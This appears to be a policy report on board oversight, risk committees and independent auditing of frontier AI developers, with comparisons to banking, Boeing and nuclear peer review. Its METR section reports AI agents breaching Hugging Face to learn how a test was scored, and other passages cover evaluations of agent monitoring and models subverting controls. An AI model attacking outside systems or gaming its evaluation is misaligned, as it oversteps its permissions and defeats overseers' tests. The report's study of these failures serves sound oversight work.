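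Investors have focused on how long this arrangement could last. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objects that Musk's extra votes expire only if he transfers the shares. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) asks whether Musk, who is 54, will still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his shares. They could then choose the directors who oversee a frontier developer, even if they knew nothing about AI.

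### Google and its two founders

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have the deciding votes but don't run the company. Its independent directors could safely overrule Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, on a new Gemini model as long as Page and Brin didn't take his side. Neither founder has a majority alone, so Pichai would need to persuade both or find other support. Alphabet's directors therefore have more room to overrule the chief executive than Meta's do, although Brin has worked on Gemini and would hardly be impartial.

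Alphabet's board also has unusual scientific expertise. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists John Hennessy, a prize-winning computer scientist who chairs the board, and Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the evolution of enzymes. Neither is an AI safety specialist, but Arnold could probably question the biology model's testers more effectively than anyone on Meta's audit and privacy committee.

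It is harder to tell which of Alphabet's committees would see the results. The audit committee is mainly responsible for financial reporting, according to Alphabet's *Audit Committee* page. Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026) reports that the board created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee seems the more natural one to review dangerous capabilities, but Google's many antitrust and privacy disputes could also take up much of its time.

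SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that works with institutional investors, urged shareholders to support a proposal to update the audit committee's charter and make the board's responsibility for AI explicit. The proposal failed at the June 2026 annual meeting, as did the other nine from shareholders. Insiders hold nearly 59 per cent of the votes, so the result shows little about what outside investors wanted. The directors may have preferred to give the subject to the new committee or keep it for the full board, so the result isn't evidence that the board neglects AI.

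Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's response to a worrying test result goes to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. These are groups of senior staff, so they resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than its board committee. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind remains a subsidiary that Google can overrule.

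### Microsoft, where no founder has control

No shareholder controls Microsoft, so its directors could dismiss Satya Nadella, the chief executive and chairman, without expecting him to vote them out. The directors would answer to large investment funds, which might dislike a costly delay but would have to organise to oppose the board.

The environmental, social and public policy committee of Microsoft's board has overseen the company's responsible AI programme. However, Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework leaves the final decision on deploying a high-risk model to executive officers or people they choose. Microsoft's independent directors are more secure in their positions than Meta's, but the company's published process gives them no larger role in deciding whether to release a model.

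An earlier episode shows that staff can bypass even an internal check. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used GPT-4, then unreleased, without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. When The New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft disputed it, then confirmed it. A director who relied on the formal process would have believed that the safety board had reviewed the model.

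Microsoft's Nadella attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft therefore hasn't made the accord's promise to have an independent board committee oversee its controls. Microsoft and Google both signed the EU's Code of Practice.

### Mistral and two Chinese developers

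Mistral, the leading French developer, is a private company run by its founders. The chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, with about 11 per cent, and took a seat on its advisory strategic committee. By signing the EU code, Mistral promised to assign oversight of severe risks from its most capable models to a board committee or another suitable body.

DeepSeek is also private. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through his hedge fund, so it began without outside investors who could demand board seats. MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 with extra votes attached to its founder's shares.

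Hong Kong's listing rules limit a founder's extra votes in two ways that US exchanges don't, and SpaceX's shareholders have neither protection. First, every share counts equally in votes to appoint or remove an independent director. A founder therefore can't use the extra votes to punish an independent director who objected to a model, though the founder's ordinary votes still count. Second, the extra votes end if the founder dies or leaves the board.

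Chinese developers generally have to pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot with the authorities before launching it, so the authorities, as well as a company's board, can stop a release. The review is largely about content, including political content, so it may not catch a model that gives dangerous help with biology.

### Missing oversight and missing information

Public documents contain much more information about some of these companies than others. US securities rules require listed companies to describe their board's role in overseeing risk. Meta's description is detailed but doesn't mention a power to halt a model, so probably no committee formally has one. Alphabet's new committee has such a broad name that it could have considerable authority over AI or almost none. A private company like DeepSeek doesn't have to publish a proxy statement, so the lack of any public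 record of a safety committee there is only weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

The accord may make board oversight clearer at its signatories, which aim to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027. It is unclear which committees they will use. Meta could choose its audit and privacy committee, since it already oversees AI and internal audit. Alphabet could use its Risk and Compliance committee. SpaceX may have to use its audit committee unless it creates a new committee. The founders of all three companies will be able to replace the committee's members if they don't like its conclusions.

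| Developer | Who holds the deciding votes | Does that person run the company? | Where AI safety would probably go on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Page and Brin together, about 53 per cent | No, Pichai does | Risk and Compliance Committee |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 61 per cent | Yes | Audit and privacy committee |
| xAI | Musk, 85 per cent of SpaceX | Yes | Audit committee, or a new one |
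| Microsoft | No single shareholder | Not applicable | Environmental, social and public policy committee |
| Mistral | Founders and private investors | Founders do | A committee or other body, under the EU code |
| DeepSeek | Liang, as founder and main backer | Yes | Private company with no duty to publish this |
| MiniMax | Founder has extra votes, but not on independent directors | Yes | Hong Kong requires a governance committee, though not one for AI safety |

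## What can internal and external audits establish?

An audit can give directors evidence that doesn't come from the managers who want to release a model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes auditing as a check against predefined criteria, such as an accounting standard. AI safety has few criteria that everyone accepts, so the words "independently audited" mean little until the auditor says what the audit covered and what would have counted as a failure.

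### Four things to audit

An auditor of the hypothetical biology model could test the model itself, or examine the filter and monitoring around it. The auditor could also check whether the company followed its own safety policy, or whether the people who approved the launch had enough information and authority to refuse it.

| Object | Question | Evidence needed | What a good result leaves open |
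|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Can a novice get dangerous help from it? | The final model, with and without safeguards, and freedom to design new tests | Whether someone finds a way round the refusals next month |
| The controls around it | Does the filter work, and does anyone respond to alerts? | System documents, logs, incident records, live tests | How dangerous the model is if the controls fail |
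| Compliance with the company's policy | Did the company run every test and get every approval it promised? | The policy in force at the time, dated results, approval records, interviews | Whether the policy was strict enough |
| The quality of governance | Could anyone have said no, and did they know enough to? | Board minutes, reporting lines, decision records, private interviews | Whether the technical claims put to the board were true |

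Gomez and colleagues count compliance with a safety policy as part of governance, but a company can follow a weak policy perfectly, so it helps to assess compliance and governance separately. A policy can also be too incomplete for an auditor to check compliance, as OpenAI's was for Critical models when the company released GPT-6 Astra. An auditor could have reported that gap but couldn't have certified that OpenAI met its own standard.

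Testing a model's behaviour takes extensive access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The testers wrote that they would need the final version of the model and the ability to train it further before they could reliably judge its risks.

Findings about a model also go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to bypass its safeguards. Findings about governance last longer and cost less to produce, but they can become disconnected from the technology. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the US credit bureau that suffered a major data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

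### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies come from other industries, though, and the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

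He also concedes that internal audit slows work, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last problem is particularly serious at a frontier developer. An auditor trained in finance could confirm that the biology test took place without noticing that the testers had barely tried to get round the model's refusals.

Gomez and colleagues discuss how to build such a team. They draw on professional standards and precedents elsewhere, but haven't tested the options at a developer.

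Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay launches. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, can use well-established methods from IT and cybersecurity. Governance audits rely mainly on documents and interviews. Covering all three gives the most durable assurance but costs the most. A developer that has to choose should probably start with the surrounding systems, since the worst known incidents of 2026 came from badly isolated tests.

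In-house auditors know the company and can examine secret material without sending it outside. However, outsiders may doubt their independence, and an engineer who moves from the safety team into internal audit may have to check controls that he or she helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company's systems and may also be trying to sell it consulting.

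Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who owns the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The arrangement can change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, began by fully outsourcing its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas. Gomez and colleagues suggest supplementing them with automated checks and rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after incidents. A rapid review could finish between two major releases, but too many reviews will take up the time of the engineers who are fixing the problem.

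An audit's findings depend on what the auditors can access. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and procedures and system documents show how it plans to do it. Only interviews, incident records and internal messages show what staff do under pressure. Model weights and detailed logs provide the strongest technical evidence, but a leak could be catastrophic.

Companies can limit this danger without refusing access. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo Research temporary access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models so that Apollo could look for scheming. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on them. If a company withholds evidence that an auditor needs, Gomez and colleagues think the auditor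 should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

Gomez and colleagues keep the usual practice of having auditors report directly to the board, which makes it harder for managers to suppress a finding. Direct reporting can't protect directors whom a founder can replace, as at Meta or SpaceX.

### What a sample can miss

Compliance auditors often examine only some of a company's decisions. Suppose a developer made 100 decisions in a year that required the risk team's approval, and skipped that approval in five cases. An auditor picks 20 of the 100 at random. The auditor misses all five violations only if every one of them is among the 80 files left unopened. The probability is:

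80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

Almost one audit in three would find no violations at a company that broke its rule five times. The auditor would have to open 45 files to bring the chance of missing all five below 5 per cent. If the company skipped only one approval, an auditor who sampled 20 files would miss it 80 per cent of the time.

Developers release few major models each year, so an auditor can check every launch. Sampling matters more for smaller, more frequent decisions, such as whether to resume a test after an alert. These decisions can be just as dangerous, as when OpenAI restarted its test before the Hugging Face breach.

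The calculation is valid only if the list of decisions is complete and the auditor, not management, chooses the files. If staff restarted a test without recording the decision, an auditor wouldn't find the restart even by reading all 100 files. The auditor would have to compare the list with records that staff don't write themselves, such as logs of computing use.

### Levels of assurance from outsiders

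*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a brief test from a thorough investigation.

| Level | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
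| 2, moderate | Months; decision records, staff interviews, partial access to a model's internals | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
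| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They call the cost estimates very uncertain, but even if the true costs were ten times higher, a trillion-dollar company could easily pay them, so secrecy and staff time are likely to be bigger obstacles than fees.

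Under the proposal, each report would also specify the model version, safety settings and other conditions on which its conclusions depend, and it would lapse when these changed significantly. A company couldn't then keep advertising an audit after replacing the model it covered.

Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out these audits. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. Their affiliations matter less for their account of what each level would miss, because those gaps seem to make audits harder to sell.

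### METR and the Hugging Face breach

METR's August 2026 report on the breach, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, shows what an outside team can learn from a developer's internal records. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board. It concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That motive would have been very hard to infer from Hugging Face's side alone.

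The report was about the agents, and their messages couldn't settle two questions about controls and governance: why OpenAI's staff let the test continue, and what the board's safety committee knew.

A month before the report came out, METR published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate such incidents and what access they might need. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR later asked OpenAI to let it analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI instead agreed to an assessment of misbehaviour in one large training run.

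Over the same summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined one of OpenAI's controls, the system it uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher for three weeks. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the premises.

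The evaluators found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. The review is therefore good evidence that the monitoring was vulnerable in July, but it provides little evidence that the problems have since been fixed.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Dario Amodei agreed to accept embedded evaluators in September 2026. Ideally, they would have nearly as much access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

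Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its six independent evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator" partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the broader aim that evaluators should also verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". That would be a compliance audit, which most outside testing of AI models has not included.

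In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that the six can't share what they learn with the rest of METR.

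Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It would therefore need Anthropic's approval to publish a finding about something like the biology model, while METR would not.

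METR's access comes closest to the second of Brundage and colleagues' levels. That access seems good enough to catch carelessness and departures from policy if METR looks in the right places, but it wouldn't rule out a hidden training run.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes its four agreements as pilots. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether models try to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

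The agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "tell you what you're missing". Slack messages and casual conversations are the kind of evidence that shows how staff work around a rule.

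OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, is a modest sign of those deeper relationships. It should include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would make it closer to an audit of governance than anything in the first phase.

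### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back, even if the fee didn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

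Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its evaluation team may not be.

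METR pays for its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Companies have given it computing credits in the past, and critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are worth disclosing, but they don't give METR as direct a reason to please Anthropic as a contract would.

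In September, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what makes evaluators independent. Under its criteria, developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. Accenture could fail the criterion on business ties if it earns much of its income by helping clients adopt Claude. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire therefore remains independently owned, though it may hope for another offer.

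Publication rules determine how much of an audit outsiders can use. At Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions on risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

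Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI is better in this respect. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions. But if an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a required test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of the most useful leads. Three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, and whom OpenAI has since dismissed, say the new terms make it easy to hide things.

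### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues followed 473 plants for two years and left about half under the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

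For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams revisited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The reforms made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

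The trial strongly supports the worry about developers choosing and paying their own auditors. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because the researchers introduced several reforms together. The repeat visits may have contributed as much as the random assignment.

Gujarat's auditors also measured quantities such as dust and chemicals against a legal limit. If two teams get different results from the biology model, one may be better at drawing out dangerous answers. Random assignment would also be difficult because there are only a handful of qualified evaluators. A state regulator that could punish plants backed the Gujarat audits, whereas the White House accord has no penalties. Better auditing of AI developers might therefore produce more honest reports without the improvement in conduct that followed in Gujarat.

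Two of the reforms would transfer fairly easily. Developers could pay into a common fund that appoints evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random selection of the first team's tests. Brundage and colleagues already want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at their third level.

### Are there enough standards and auditors?

Sceptics can reasonably object that the field isn't ready. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could satisfy the White House accord with assessments of very different rigour. Her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right. A superficial audit could even weaken board oversight, because directors might rely on the certificate instead of asking questions.

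Some standards are emerging. One, AEF-1, sets rules for evaluators of frontier AI, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. Desai also welcomes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines a familiar security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This should help businesses that buy agents, although it wasn't designed to assess whether a developer's next model could help someone start a pandemic.

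Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones, modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the accounting firms that audit US listed companies. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would need to show that it could accredit an auditor its founders disliked.

The shortage of people is harder to fix. The people who best understand how to test a frontier model often work for a frontier developer or used to, so strict waiting periods would exclude many of the most capable candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for the parts it can't do itself. Money from Accenture, Anthropic and METR's donors will help train more people, but not in time for the accord signatories' first deadlines in December and January.

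The shortage affects some kinds of audit less than others. Ordinary auditors already know how to compare a company's promises with its records, and they would need an AI specialist only to judge the quality of a test. A compliance audit is therefore one of the easiest to start with, and California's SB 53 gives the result legal weight. Yet Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

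## Have stronger boards and risk officers made other industries safer?

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee only in 2024, and other frontier developers' committees are just as new, so nobody can tell from their records whether such committees prevent harm. Banks, aircraft makers and nuclear plants have much longer records, and researchers and courts have examined some of their failures in detail.

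### Banks with powerful risk managers

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve and now one of Anthropic's trustees, said of the 2007–08 financial crisis that senior managers at some firms hadn't fully appreciated their exposure to subprime mortgages. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether banks with powerful risk managers did better. It covered 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the country's banking assets in 2007.

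They scored each bank every year on six things:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

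The researchers used a statistical technique to combine the six into one index, so they didn't have to decide which mattered most. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample.

In a comparison between banks, an index one standard deviation higher was followed by 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the next year. When each bank was compared with itself over time, the figure was 13.2 per cent. These reductions are useful but modest. The typical loss on a very bad day would fall from 4.7 per cent to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent.

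Banks that scored high on the index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during it. Those two results seemed to depend more on the board committee's experience and activity than on the chief risk officer's relative pay, which supports the case for putting experts on safety committees. In 69 per cent of the yearly observations of banks, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

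It is hard to show that stronger risk management makes banks safer. A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and pay its risk officer well, in which case the officer isn't what makes it safer. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and strengthen its risk team at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. They still found a link with lower tail risk, but they consider it very difficult to separate the two explanations. Banks of similar size also often do similar business, so their appetite for risk may change together.

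They also found that banks that lost more in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks, and didn't strengthen it any faster. Companies don't reliably become more careful after a bad shock, so the Hugging Face breach may not be enough by itself to make OpenAI reform.

### Committees that the law required

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided something closer to an experiment. The act and its later rules required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the banks that had to create these functions with banks that already had them.

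Risk fell in both groups after the law, but it fell no more at the banks that had to set up a committee. The researchers also found no clear difference between banks just above and just below the $10 billion line. At banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, share prices became more volatile relative to the comparison group, by about 23 per cent of the typical level. But only four banks had to do this, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The committee result rests on only 14 banks, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

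The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured a risk officer's standing and a committee's quality, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the officer and committee existed. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's study had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, but in 2009 that person was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues stress that they can't say whether voluntarily creating a risk committee makes a bank safer. They suggest that some banks may have filled the new posts without giving them any power. Meanwhile, banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their annual filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

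An influential risk officer can also lead a bank to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) notes that many banks appointed chief risk officers and then greatly increased their holdings of new, untested derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that risk officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". Other managers may also have become less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. At a frontier developer, a risk officer with this attitude would have the filter on the hypothetical biology model improved only enough to pass the test.

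Banking had regulators and measurable losses, but its shared liability encouraged risk-taking. Ellul and Yerramilli point out that deposit insurance and expected government rescues gave a bank's lenders less reason to restrain it.

### What Boeing's directors knew

Boeing's directors knew very little about the safety of their most important aircraft, the 737 MAX, even though aviation is regulated more strictly than AI development and a crash is impossible to overlook. The fullest account comes from shareholders' allegations, which were never tested at trial. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn summarised them in a Delaware ruling, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

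None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee covered risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. When the board approved the 737 MAX in 2011, no director asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were present. Middle managers ran Boeing's internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors.

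The larger engines tended to push the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software to push it down. The software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain it. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, separately warned about dangerous pressure on production, writing that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Neither his warning nor similar complaints from other employees reached the board.

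On October 29, 2018, the software forced a Lion Air flight into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors about the crash a week later. In a half-page email, he told them the fleet was safe and didn't mention the software. When The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software, he told them the article was "categorically false".

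Boeing's directors first met about the crash on November 23, in an optional call with no minutes. In its talking points, management explained the software this time, but also blamed the airline's repair shop and denied that Boeing had hidden anything. At a two-day meeting in December, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo whose topics included the crash. In February, it decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs.

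The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated that the existing fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. The next fatal crash, on March 10, 2019, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet after the first crash. But by December 2018 the directors knew enough to ask much harder questions and had the authority to investigate, so they lacked willingness as well as information.

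Zurn ruled in September 2021 that the shareholders could pursue both kinds of claim that the oversight duty allows: that the directors had no system for reporting on aircraft safety, and that they had ignored a warning. The board agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, and the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also promised to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

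Boeing had already changed how its board oversaw safety. A temporary committee began examining safety in April 2019, although only one director attended more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and operation of the company's aircraft, and the next month it set up a way for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors.

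Over four years later, on January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at the Renton factory had removed the panel for a repair without anyone recording the removal, then refitted it without its four bolts.

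The committee may have prevented other accidents, so this failure doesn't prove that it was useless. But manufacturing was part of its job, and the 2018 warning had been about the same factory. Even with a better reporting line, a board won't learn about a fact that nobody writes down.

The FAA did more than the board to stop the 737 MAX from flying, since it grounded the planes while Boeing was still defending them. The FAA's earlier oversight was weak because it often let Boeing regulate itself and depended on what Boeing disclosed. Other manufacturers also had little financial reason to look for Boeing's mistakes. Airbus didn't have to pay for the crashes, and it competed for the same customers.

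### Peer review at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry founded INPO after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 to share good practice and lessons from mistakes, an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Teams that include experienced operators visit each plant and report on its strengths and weaknesses. INPO then scores the plant from one, the best, to four. It keeps the scores private and usually leaves out a plant's name when it passes lessons on to others.

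Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to these harsh private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to fines or public embarrassment. In 2007, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. A chief executive with a poor score therefore has to face people who run similar plants and can recognise an excuse. The results can also go to the utility's own directors, and some utilities, such as Duke Energy, have a board committee for nuclear operations.

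Peer pressure doesn't always work. INPO's reviews hadn't fixed the problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania by 1987, when the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a severe assessment of its management, and the chairman and president soon left.

The owners also have a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's liability insurance covers, all reactor owners must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation.

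Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. According to many accounts of the industry, better-rated plants also pay lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The size of any discount is hard to establish, but being unable to get insurance would hurt a plant much more than paying a slightly higher premium.

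US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time in the three years before Claims Journal's article. This measures reliability rather than safety, although a plant with frequent faults tends to do badly on both. Nobody can isolate INPO's contribution, because every US plant belongs to it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, credits several causes in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), including the utilities' own culture, INPO and a strong independent regulator. INPO and the regulator still work together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

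### What frontier AI lacks

Comparisons with these industries, such as the one Anthropic makes with bank examiners, are more accurate about the roles than about the pressures that make people take those roles seriously.

| Condition | Banking | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that outsiders can measure | Share losses, bad loans | Crashes, faults in service | Unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures | Some incidents, with no common definition |
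| A regulator that can stop the activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the EU and China; no general federal power in the US |
| Liability shared with competitors | Partly, through deposit insurance | No | Yes | No |
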